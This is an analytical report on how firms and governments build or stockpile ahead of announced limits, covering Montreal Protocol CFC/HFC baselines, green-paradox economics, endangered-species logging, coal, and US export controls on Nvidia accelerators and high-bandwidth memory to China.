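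The HFC cut-off dates fall on the first day of each set of baseline years. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) traces the wording on these dates to the governments' 2016 decision, so companies had more than three years' notice of the first date and more than seven of the second. Plants built during that time could still qualify for funding. A plant that opened in 2021 could not qualify, but its output still raised China's baseline, just as a CFC plant opened in late 1995 would have. The rules also allow compensation for companies that switched from HCFCs to powerful HFCs at their own expense before 2025.

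Producers have also gained clearer rights to compensation. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) records India's proposal, during that year's negotiations, to count the profit lost by closing a plant as a cost of conversion. In December 2024 the committee put lost profit, dismantling and compensation for workers who lose their jobs on the list of costs it can pay for HFC producers. In 1996 it had expected scrap sales to cover the cost of dismantling a CFC plant. An owner deciding today whether to keep an HFC plant open can therefore expect more kinds of compensation than CFC producers could when the fund first set its rules.

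## 2003 to 2017: economic models of building before a limit, and their tests

Between 2003 and 2017, economists modelled how oil owners, foresters and governments behave when they expect a limit, and tested some of the models against real laws. People did act early, but how much they did so depended on what they gained and whether they could act quickly without anyone else's consent.

### When a doomed plant is worth building

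In an invented example, a tonne of annual CFC capacity costs $1,500 to build and earns $250 a year for five years, after which a treaty closes the plant. Before interest, the capacity earns $1,250 in total. The owner would lose $250, so they don't build it.

Now suppose the owner sees a 60 per cent chance that a fund will pay $3,000 for each tonne of capacity closed, which is close to what China received per tonne in 1999. The expected payment is $1,800 per tonne, which turns the $250 loss into an expected profit of $1,550. If the fund excludes capacity built after a cut-off date that has already passed, the owner is back to losing $250 per tonne.

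However, the owner has to believe that governments will keep to the date. Since $250 is a twelfth of $3,000, the owner needs only a one-in-twelve chance that governments will relax the rule, as they later did for HCFC factories, to break even.

A baseline can make the same plant worth building without any compensation. Under the CFC timetable, an extra tonne in each of the three baseline years gave a country the right to make about seven tonnes later, while its limit fell from 100 to 50 and then 15 per cent of the baseline:

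(5.5 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.15) = 6.95 tonnes

If the owner receives those rights and each is worth more than about $36, they cover the $250 loss. But the rights belong to the country, and the owner benefits only if the government shares out quotas according to past output. The rights are also worth nothing if demand falls below the limit.

### Sinn's green paradox

The best-known model of acting before a limit concerns fossil fuels. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, argued that climate policies which tighten over time can speed up warming, because fuel owners sell more before the policies become strict.

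An oil owner can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. In 2006 a barrel sold for about $65 and cost about $10 to produce, so the owner made a profit of about $55. Invested at 5 per cent interest, that becomes $57.75 after a year. The owner will wait only if they expect to make at least that much profit by selling the barrel next year.

A tax on this profit does not affect when the owner sells if the rate never changes. At 20 per cent, the owner loses a fifth of the money whether the sale is this year or next. But if the owner expects the rate to rise to 30 per cent next year, waiting leaves about $40 after tax, while selling now leaves $44, plus a year's interest. Owners therefore sell sooner, today's price falls and people burn more oil. Sinn called this the "green paradox".

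He applied the argument to subsidies for wind power, better insulation and anything else that reduces demand for fossil fuels. Such policies lower today's price, which encourages owners to leave oil in the ground, but they also lower the price owners expect in the future, giving them a reason to extract it now. The second effect is stronger if the policy tightens quickly enough.

Sinn calculated that a tax on the selling price brings extraction forward if the tax rate grows faster than the owner's discount rate multiplied by the share of extraction costs in the price. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and extraction costs at 15 per cent of the price, the limit on the tax rate's growth is 0.75 per cent a year. A tax that started at 10 per cent of the price could rise to only about 10.08 per cent the next year without bringing extraction forward, and almost any gradual climate policy would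 exceed that.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that owners will eventually extract everything. If they do, a policy can affect the timing of carbon emissions but not the total. Sinn defended the assumption by arguing that no substitute is good enough to put a ceiling on the price of fossil fuels. He argued that hydrogen takes up too much space for helicopters and fighter planes, and that biofuels compete with food for land. He accepted that the pattern could be different if such a ceiling existed, and that high extraction costs weaken the paradox or even reverse it. If some of the oil stays underground permanently, a limit can reduce total emissions even though it causes some of them to happen earlier.

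The model fits CFCs only in part. Selling a barrel of oil leaves its owner with less to sell later, but making CFCs this year does not reduce what a plant can make next year. A coming ban therefore gives the plant's owner no reason to raise output, unless customers want to stockpile or the output counts towards a baseline. Expectations can still affect what people build. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) describes a model by Smulders and others that has no exhaustible resource. In it, people who expect a limit invest in equipment beforehand, and emissions rise because using the equipment causes pollution.

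### What happens if talks fail

Governments may have another reason to build early if they still have to negotiate the limit. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that first choose their policies separately, for example how much to invest in clean equipment. Later they negotiate how much each may emit and whether one should pay the other. If the talks fail, each emits as much as suits it.

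What the two sides would get in that case is the disagreement point. The model assumes that each side receives at least this much from a deal, plus a share of whatever the deal adds. For region A:

A's result = D_A + α × (S − D_A − D_B)

D_A and D_B are what A and B get if the talks fail, S is their combined payoff if they agree, and α is A's share of the gain, between 0 and 1. Money A has already spent is not in the formula, because A cannot get it back whether or not they agree.

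Suppose regions A and B would each get 10 without a deal and a combined 40 with one. If they split the gain from a deal equally, each ends up with 20. Now suppose A builds more polluting plants before the talks. Without a deal, A would still get 10, but B would suffer more pollution and get only 4. The plants also reduce S, the combined payoff with a deal, to 38. A then gets 10 + ½ × (38 − 14) = 22, and B gets 16. A gains 2, although the combined payoff falls by 2. If the plants cost A less than 2 to build, it will build them.

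Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect. It is strongest when a region can claim most of the gain from a deal and when the other side suffers most from pollution.

A region with little bargaining power has a different reason to invest less in clean equipment. A deal would give it little more than it would get without one, so it prepares for the talks to fail, in which case it would pollute more and have less use for clean equipment. The published version, Beccherle and Tirole (2011), calls this "effort substitution". A third effect arises if each additional tonne of pollution does more harm than the last. By committing itself to pollute more, one region then gives the other a reason to pollute less if the talks fail.

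Together, these effects make emissions *after* the agreement higher than if the regions had negotiated at the start. In some versions of the model, depending on the form of the costs, emissions are even higher than if the regions had never negotiated. But in the simplest symmetric version, the first two effects together lead each region to invest the same amount as it would have if it had expected no talks.

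Small countries behave strategically too. They have little bargaining power, but nearly all the harm from their pollution falls on others, and in the model these two facts offset each other.

Selling pollution permits in advance has a similar effect to building plants. A government that has already sold permits for future years loses less when it issues more of them and their price falls, so it is likely to allow more pollution if talks fail. Other governments know this. Beccherle and Tirole conclude that countries unable to agree on an ambitious treaty should at least limit permits that companies can buy now and use later. A baseline that rises with current output creates a similar problem.

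The formula helps explain the leverage that China and India had in 1990. Other governments feared that CFC use in the two countries would grow, which made the disagreement point (the outcome without a deal) worse for rich countries and increased what they would pay for a deal. The model assumes that governments choose their investments with the talks in mind. There is no sign that China did, but a country can benefit from this kind of leverage without planning it.

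### Hold-up and clean technology

The hold-up problem arises when one side has spent money it cannot recover and the other side uses this to demand better terms. Someone who expects this will invest less.

Bård Harstad applied the idea to climate treaties in papers published in 2012 and 2016. In his model, countries choose how much to invest in renewable energy and how much to emit, but they can negotiate only about emissions. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that they will agree on limits that leave them all with the same amount of energy, however much each has invested. For example, if a deal gives two countries 100 units each and one already gets 30 from wind, it is allowed to produce 70 from fossil fuels, while the other can produce all 100 that way. The first country has paid for wind turbines but gets no more energy than the second.

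Some evidence suggests that negotiators think like this. The New York Times reported in 2008 that leaders of countries seeking concessions said Denmark had a "built-in advantage" because it already used more renewable energy.

In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad (2016) found that countries can end up worse off with short agreements than with none, because they invest less when they expect another round of talks soon. This is more likely when there are many countries, and when clean equipment is expensive and lasts a long time. Once the investment decisions have been made, every country gains from a deal on emissions, so the finding isn't a reason for governments to refuse to negotiate.

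Harstad's remedy is a long commitment that governments can renegotiate. *Designing Climate Treaties*, his 2015 brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, recommends commitments that stay in force indefinitely unless every member accepts a change. When a treaty is about to expire, a country that depends on a polluting industry can hold out for better terms, because there will be no limits if talks fail. If a strict treaty continues instead, its limits still apply after talks fail. In Harstad's 2010 draft, countries with poor technology are then desperate for a new deal, so they invest more in advance to avoid being in that position.

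China and India moved from the first situation towards the second when they joined the Montreal Protocol. After that, the agreed CFC timetable would continue even if later talks failed, and an industry that could not meet it became a weakness. They moved only part of the way because the treaty let a developing country plead that it had received too little help.

Climate treaties don't provide a proper test of these bargaining models. Harstad counts only two global agreements, Kyoto and Paris, and considers that too few. The best tests of early action come from laws that affected thousands of forest plots or hundreds of power plants.

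### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. Under the Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the woodpeckers' habitat, but they may cut down similar forest that has no woodpeckers. In the late 1980s, official guidelines required private owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. An owner who left 200 acres of mature pine standing could lose between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber income.

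Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, argue that an owner should cut timber early if the expected loss from waiting is more than the cost of cutting too soon. The expected loss is the chance that the birds will come, times the chance that officials will find them, times the income the owner would then lose.

To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, carried out in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners cut 385 of the plots between the two surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies near each plot and compared the plots, controlling for the age, species and value of the trees. The table gives their estimates of the chance that an owner cut a plot during those years.

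| Age of trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger than owners near few colonies. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut very early than that everyone cut slightly early. The landowner Ben Cone, for example, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40 to keep more woodpeckers from settling.

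They estimate that early cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies in the state. Between 21 and 67 of these would have been in the Sandhills region, where private land had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. The researchers assume that birds would have moved into all the forest that owners cut early, so these figures are closer to a maximum than a forecast.

The statistical evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming. The effect is significant for counts of colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5, perhaps because owners very close to the birds were already under restrictions and could not cut. The places with the most woodpeckers are also mostly in the Sandhills, so some other difference between that region and the rest of the sample could account for part of the result. But Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near the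 birds were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

Lueck and Michael briefly mention a case that is closer to a grace period. In 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area in a few months.

### Coal before the sulphur limits

A law signed in November 1990 limited sulphur dioxide from American power plants. The limits took effect in January 1995 for 263 of the older, dirtier generating units and in 2000 for most of the rest. If Sinn was right, mine owners should have sold more coal before the limits took effect, especially high-sulphur coal, which would be the hardest to sell later. Di Maria and colleagues looked for lower coal prices, more coal burned and a switch to coal with more sulphur.

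They compared the plants in the first group with others that already had to meet strict federal standards and so had little freedom to burn dirtier coal. If only the first group changed its behaviour after 1990, the coming limits were the likely reason.

Coal prices fell on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price. The plants as a group did not burn significantly more coal, although those with more freedom to buy on the spot market did. They also did not switch to coal with more sulphur, and some bought cleaner coal. In the published version, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) conclude that Sinn's mechanism may have operated but that market conditions and other regulations largely prevented a green paradox.

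The evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on how much coal the plants burned. It comes from comparing different years, and rail freight became cheaper over that period, which made western coal more attractive to power companies in the Midwest. Comparing two groups of plants in the same years avoids much of this problem.

### Climate bills that never passed

In 2009 and 2010, the US Congress considered putting a price on carbon emissions and then gave up. This allowed economists to see what traders did while they expected a limit and after they stopped expecting one.

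Lemoine (2013) showed in theory that a future carbon price should make coal cheaper in the short term. The version published in 2017, *Green expectations*, reports that coal futures (contracts for delivery at a later date) rose when the Senate's effort to pass a carbon pricing bill collapsed in 2010. The rise seems to have come from storage. Stockpiled coal is worth less if burning it will soon be expensive, so owners who expect a carbon price have a reason to use up their stocks. After the bill failed, they had more reason to keep coal.

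Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. That is only about a day's worth of US emissions, though the bill was never certain to pass and would not have cut emissions until after 2013.

In *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, Norman and Schlenker (2024) compared daily oil futures prices with a prediction market in which people bet on whether the main climate bill would pass. When the bill's chances improved, oil futures fell, and contracts for more distant dates fell further. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 per cent. This effect is much larger than Lemoine's, but it is a price-based estimate of what would have happened, not a measurement of extra oil burned.

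### Why some rushed and others did not

A forest owner could hire a logging crew and cut the trees before any woodpeckers arrived. Power companies had much less freedom because they bought most of their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average. Spot purchases grew only from 10 to 20 per cent of transactions. Many coal plants also ran as close to full capacity as they could, so they had little chance to burn more when coal became cheaper. Some plants needed state regulators' approval for their plans to meet the new limits, and those plants reduced the sulphur in their coal early.

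The gains also differed in how long they lasted. An owner who cut old pines removed the risk of woodpecker restrictions for decades. A power company that burned extra coal in 1993 got only one year of cheaper fuel, because the law based its allowances on fuel use in 1985 to 1987. If the allowances had depended on fuel use in 1992 to 1994, power companies would have had the same incentive as CFC producers in the baseline years, and the results might have been quite different.

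The rush to cut timber also faded when the rules became less costly to owners. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. A 1992 draft manual had roughly halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995, owners who promised to protect the birds they already had would face no restrictions if more arrived. Another possible explanation is that the most worried owners had already cut their trees. The same act reduced logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, presumably because public managers had no timber income of their own to lose.

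Some people may have known too little about a coming limit to act before it took effect. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) found that timber companies responded to the risk of woodpeckers but other private owners did not. China's small foam makers were in a similar position, since many had never heard of the CFC limits.

Prices respond more readily than quantities in these studies. Traders can change a futures price within minutes of news about a bill, but burning more coal requires a spare furnace, a storage yard or a willing customer. A fall in price after an announcement is therefore good evidence that people expect a limit, but much weaker evidence that they are producing or using more because of it.

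## 2019 to 2023: buying chips before the first US controls

Chinese buyers of American chips had much shorter formal notice than CFC producers did. The grace periods in US chip rules between 2020 and 2023 ranged from zero to about four months, while developing countries knew about their CFC limits more than a decade ahead. Huawei still built up a large stock of chips, and in 2023 four Chinese internet companies ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia accelerators, though most of these probably never arrived. China's purchases in 2023 seem to have grown about as fast as everyone else's, so the AI boom probably explains more of them than fear of new controls does.

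| | Grace period | Quantity reported | Evidence for the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Huawei, May 2020 | About 120 days, for chips already in production | Enough for somewhere between a few months and two years | Company statement, analyst's estimate |
| Tighter Huawei rule, August 2020 | 28 days, for chips already in production | Same stock | Same |
| Nvidia A100 and H100, August 2022 | None | $400 million of expected sales at risk | Company filing |
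| Nvidia A800 and H800, October 2023 | 30 days announced, 6 in practice | 100,000 A800s for 2023, $4 billion of chips for 2024 | Newspaper reports with unnamed sources |

### Huawei's stockpile

The United States began restricting Huawei's supplies in 2019. An American official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the company had found ways round the restrictions, mainly by using chip factories abroad. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips that those factories made for Huawei with American equipment.

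The rule took effect the same day but exempted chips already in production. A factory that had started making a chip by 15 May could ship it without a licence until mid-September, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"* (2020). This gave Huawei four months to collect those chips but no time to order more. The Montreal Protocol had a similar exemption for unfinished CFC plants in industrialised countries.

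The department tightened the rule on 17 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also ended a temporary licence that had allowed some trade with Huawei. The legal news site JD Supra (2020) describes a second exemption, for chips already in production, which also ended on 14 September, 28 days after the change.

Most of Huawei's buying probably had little to do with either exemption. In March 2021 the company said it had spent a large amount of cash over the previous two years on stockpiling chips, according to China Daily, so the buying must have started in about the spring of 2019, a year before the rule on foreign factories. Huawei said it was responding to US restrictions, although by 2021 a worldwide chip shortage also gave every electronics company a reason to hold more stock.

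It is unclear how long the stock would last. Cha covered the same presentation for a South Korean newspaper in *Event on the 31st* and quoted Ken Hu, Huawei's rotating chairman, as saying that the company had stockpiled enough chips "for two years". China Daily reported instead that Huawei had spent two years buying chips, and did not say how long they would last. One of the reporters may have misunderstood a translated remark. China Daily's more modest version is perhaps safer, because the newspaper is state-owned and has no obvious reason to play down a Chinese company's reserves.

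Fortune (2021) reported that an analyst named Shah estimated Huawei's chip stock would run out by the end of June 2021, at most nine and a half months after the last exempt shipments. Shah thought it might last a little longer because Huawei needed fewer chips after selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand.

Huawei's sales fell soon after the exemptions ended. Revenue in the last quarter of 2020 was 11 per cent lower than a year earlier. Revenue for all of 2020 was 891.4 billion yuan (Huawei, 2021). Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* gives 636.8 billion yuan for the following year, 29 per cent less. Part of this drop came from the sale of Honor, so it does not show when the chips ran out.

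Both estimates could be right for different products, because a phone maker needs millions of advanced chips and a company selling network equipment needs far fewer. China Daily reported that Huawei said it could supply its customers, "especially various enterprises", which suggests that the company was more confident about supplying businesses than about supplying phones.

### The August 2022 letters

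The first controls on AI accelerators took effect without notice on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 accelerators to China or Russia. *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) quotes the company's filing. AMD also reported new restrictions (Fortune, 2022).

The government used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security rarely sends such letters, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). They leave buyers no time to react. Nvidia disclosed its letter on 31 August, so most Chinese customers would have learned of the limit five days after it took effect.

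Nvidia had expected to sell about $400 million of the affected products to China that quarter. This figure comes from a company filing, so it is fairly reliable, but it measures expected sales, not how many A100s Chinese companies already owned.

On 1 September 2022 Nvidia announced that the US government had granted it some temporary permissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). Nvidia could make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100. It could also make exports needed to support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and fill orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023.

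These permissions were mainly for Nvidia's benefit, although they look like a grace period of up to a year. The company had engineers and warehouses in China and Hong Kong and would have had trouble serving customers elsewhere if it could not move chips through there. The permissions contained no mention of sales to Chinese customers.

### How the A800 stayed below the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued general rules that took the same approach as the August letter. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says they covered any future Nvidia chip that reached certain thresholds for peak computing performance and for the speed of its links to other chips. Converge Digest (2022) reported that the August letter had set both thresholds at roughly the level of the A100.

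The links between chips matter because a large AI model is too big for one chip. Developers divide the work among thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the accelerators idle for longer. A fast chip with slow links may therefore be less useful for training the largest models.

But a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both computing speed and link speed. Nvidia could therefore keep the full computing speed and slow down the links. It did this with the A800, a version of the A100 for China, and later with the H800, a version of the H100.

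The slower links seem to have been a fairly small drawback for buyers. Fortune (2024) describes the new chips as complying with the rules while offering the same advanced capabilities, and the US government later treated them as a loophole. So under the two thresholds, Chinese companies could buy accelerators close to the best available for about another year. Nobody had announced this extra year or its end date.

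Chinese companies don't seem to have rushed to buy the A800 at first. Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), which covers the year to January 2023, records $2.17 billion in charges for excess inventory. Most of this was for gaming and data-centre chips of the A100's generation, and Nvidia attributed the surplus particularly to lower expected demand in China. If Chinese companies had been buying every A800 they could get in late 2022, Nvidia would have had less reason to expect a surplus.

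This is only moderate evidence against a rush. The charges combine gaming and data-centre products, and Chinese lockdowns had hurt sales. The controls also prevented Nvidia from selling A100s to China, regardless of demand there.

### The $5 billion of orders

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year, and had bought another $4 billion of Nvidia accelerators for delivery in 2024. The figures, also carried by Malay Mail (2023), came from several unnamed people. Other outlets later repeated them without independent confirmation.

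The first order works out to $10,000 per chip. At that price, the $4 billion second order would buy another 400,000 chips, for a total of 500,000. The real total was probably lower, because the second order may have included many H800s, which would have cost more. If the average price for 2024 was $20,000, for example, the two orders together came to 300,000 chips.

News outlets gave different reasons for the orders. The subheading of the Financial Times' *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (2023) mentions concern that the United States would soon restrict exports. TMTPost's *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* describes the companies as hoarding chips for an AI race. In Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, Nvidia said that internet companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often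 order many months ahead. This is plausible, but Nvidia also had a reason to say it, since it would not have wanted Washington to think that its customers were buying ahead of new restrictions.

The orders are also weaker evidence than purchases. Nvidia says in its 2024 annual report that customers can generally cancel or delay orders with little notice and no penalty. A company that fears a ban can therefore order more than it needs and cancel if the ban never comes.

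### Six days instead of thirty

The United States closed the loophole on 17 October 2023. Nvidia (2023) told the US securities regulator that day that the new rule covered the A800, the H800 and several other chips, and would take effect thirty days after publication.

The new rule no longer exempted chips for having slow links. It used "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. The rule also used a measure of performance relative to the chip's size.

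On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023) reports that the change covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 4,800, and that the government normally gives companies a few weeks to ship existing orders. The grace period for these chips lasted six days. The rule also covered Nvidia's gaming card, the RTX 4090, but the early start did not apply to it.

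Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and had been pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before mid-November. The rule now threatened $5 billion of orders. This is the clearest sign in this episode of a rush to beat a deadline, and Nvidia, the seller, drove much of it.

If the Journal's report is right, the 100,000 A800s ordered for 2023 had probably arrived by October. Some chips meant for 2024 may have arrived during the six days, but shipping many so quickly would have been hard. By its 2024 annual report, Nvidia had received no licences to ship the restricted products to China, so most of the $4 billion order was probably never filled, at least with the chips the companies had chosen.

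The figure of 100,000 is far below what China as a whole received. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2023 that China and other affected destinations had consistently accounted for about 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue over the previous few quarters, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia sees Q4 sales of $20 billion*. Nvidia earned $29.1 billion in data-centre revenue from February to October 2023, so these destinations would have bought $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion of the restricted products. At $10,000 each, that is several hundred thousand accelerators, although some of the money paid for more expensive chips or came from buyers outside China.

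### Stockpiling or the AI boom?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about three months after the first letter to Nvidia. Companies around the world then began buying accelerators, which makes it hard to tell what Chinese companies would have bought if they had expected no further controls.

Purchases in other countries, where companies faced no threat of controls, provide a rough comparison. If fear of controls was driving China's purchases, they should have grown faster than those elsewhere, and China's share of Nvidia's sales should have risen. The table combines the revenue in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* with the shares that Kress gave. It assumes that China's share was already 20 to 25 per cent at the start of the period.

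| | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Estimated sales to China and other affected destinations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | $3.6 billion | $0.7–0.9 billion |
| August to October 2023 | $14.5 billion | $2.9–3.6 billion |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | $18.4 billion | about $0.9 billion (China only) |

Nvidia's sales to the affected destinations grew about fourfold in nine months, but so did its total sales. Those destinations' share of the total stayed roughly steady, as we would expect if Chinese companies wanted accelerators for the same reasons as other buyers.

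Buyers could still have stockpiled some chips while the share stayed roughly steady. If it rose from 20 to 25 per cent, the affected destinations would have bought about $0.7 billion more in the last quarter before the rule than at the old share. Nvidia also could not make enough of its best chips to meet demand, so sales partly reflect how it divided them among customers, and Chinese companies may have wanted many more than they got. The affected destinations also included Middle Eastern countries, whose purchases could have changed differently from China's.

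The fall in chip sales to China after October 2023 doesn't show whether buyers had stockpiled. Early buying normally causes a slump after a deadline, but here the law prohibited further sales, so they would have collapsed anyway. The loss mattered little to Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue still grew by 27 per cent that quarter.

Stockpiling seems most likely in the orders for 2024. They were four times as large as the reported A800 order for 2023, and the companies could cancel them. But Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue more than tripled between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, so companies might have ordered nearly as much just because they expected the boom to continue.

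Accelerators also lose value in storage, because better ones soon replace them. Nvidia had announced the successor to the H100 by November 2023, according to Fortune (2023). This weakens the case for hoarding, but less so in China, where a company that expected to be cut off from newer chips would expect its old ones to keep their value for longer.

How soon the companies installed the chips would be better evidence of stockpiling than how many they bought. If they installed most of the A800s within a few weeks, they were meeting current demand, even if fear of controls made them order sooner, but they were stockpiling if they kept thousands in boxes for a year. Delivery records and their data centres' electricity use could show which they did.

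The dates of individual orders would also help. A jump in orders in both China and America after ChatGPT's release would suggest that the AI boom drove them. A second jump in Chinese orders alone, after reports of tighter controls, would be better explained by fear of the controls. Di Maria and colleagues compared coal plants in this way, but doing so for chips would require order records that Nvidia and its customers have little reason to publish.

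## 2024: stockpiling memory and equipment before the December controls

The evidence of stockpiling is stronger for memory than for accelerators. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad. Huawei probably took most of them, but it needed only about 2 to 3 million for the accelerators it made in 2024. Its remaining stacks kept production going through 2025. Chinese memory makers were still not ready to replace the foreign supply when it ran low.

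### Why memory limits accelerator output

An AI accelerator is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies, which do the calculations, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Whichever part runs out first limits how many accelerators Huawei can make. With 2 million processor dies and 4 million HBM stacks, it would have enough dies for 1 million accelerators but only enough memory for 500,000.

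Each stack of high-bandwidth memory is a pile of memory dies. According to the research group Epoch AI, thousands of short connections link the stack to the processor through a base with dense copper wiring and carry far more data than ordinary memory can send through a circuit board. The stacks are difficult to make, and Huawei still got them from abroad in 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this dependence on imports as a reason for the memory control it announced on 2 December 2024. Exporters had to comply from 31 December with that control and with many of the new controls on chipmaking machines announced the same day.

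### Five months of warning

Chinese companies were buying heavily long before December. In early August, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and a number of start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected American restrictions (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). Tencent and some satellite manufacturers were buying it too. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best memory on sale. The report relied on three unnamed sources, one of whom said that purchases had increased since early 2024 and that China had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

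Reuters had reported the planned limits on HBM the week before, so buyers had about five months until the control took effect, although the formal grace period was only 29 days. Patel and colleagues blame the American government and the press for giving so much warning.

The purchases of early 2024 cannot have been a reaction to that report. Perhaps the buyers guessed that controls on memory were coming, since the rules of 2022 and 2023 had restricted accelerators but left an obvious gap by letting companies buy memory and build their own. Huawei was also making more accelerators and needed memory for them.

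The 30 per cent figure fits both explanations. It is China's share of Samsung's sales alone, and it was high partly because Samsung had few other large customers for its HBM. An investment director quoted by Yang and colleagues said that American AI companies had already booked all the other manufacturers' capacity. SK Hynix had sold its entire output for 2024 and nearly all its output for 2025, and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023.

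Samsung's position also helps explain how such a large stock was possible. It had memory to sell and was about to lose China, the main market for that memory. If it had had a queue of American customers, it would have had little to spare for the Chinese rush. Nvidia had been in a similar position in October 2023, when it tried to deliver Chinese orders early.

### Thirteen million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million memory stacks directly to China. Seven million of these arrived after the control was announced but before companies had to comply. Other manufacturers and indirect shipments bring the total to 13 million.

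On these figures, more than half of the total reached China in 29 days, or about 240,000 stacks a day. At $15 a gigabyte, a price Epoch AI uses in its estimates, 7 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would cost only about $1.7 billion. They would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs if Huawei wasted none.

The timing is less certain than the total. Samsung could hardly have made 7 million extra stacks in a month, so either it already had many ready to ship or the shipments took longer. Patel and colleagues themselves also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", and Epoch AI says the stock was built up in the last few months of 2024.

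The effect of the grace period depends on when Samsung shipped the 7 million stacks. If they all left after 2 December, a rule with immediate effect, like the August 2022 letter to Nvidia, would have kept more than half of the total out of China. If most left in October and November, the press reports prompted those shipments and the 29-day grace period added little.

Thirteen million is also probably more than was in storage at any one time. Epoch AI treats it as the stock that existed when the control began, but Patel and colleagues describe it as the amount China had procured, and some of that had already gone into accelerators by then.

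Even so, ordinary demand cannot explain purchases on this scale. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the smaller 910B, which needs four memory stacks. That comes to between 2 and 3 million stacks, before manufacturing losses. Huawei's much higher output in 2025 used about 6 million more. Chinese companies had therefore bought enough for both years, with several million to spare, while they could still place new orders. No such comparison exists for the accelerators they bought in 2023.

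There is also some physical evidence. When investigators took apart a 910C, according to Epoch AI, they found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### How long the stock lasts

Each 910C accelerator uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure that Patel and colleagues give.

Huawei could not have made that many. Epoch AI assumes that other Chinese companies took a fifth of the memory. It also assumes that a fifth of accelerators fail when Huawei's suppliers assemble them, which means each working 910C uses up ten memory stacks instead of eight.

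Dividing the number of accelerators by monthly output then gives the months of supply. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's 2025 output at 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 other Ascends. If the others were all 910Bs, which have half as much memory as 910Cs, total output in memory terms is equivalent to 729,000 910Cs, or about 61,000 a month.

| | All the memory, no losses | Huawei's share, with losses |
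|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Stacks used per working 910C | 8 | 10 |
| 910Cs the stock can supply | 1.6 million | 1.04 million |
| Months of supply at 61,000 a month | 27 | 17 |

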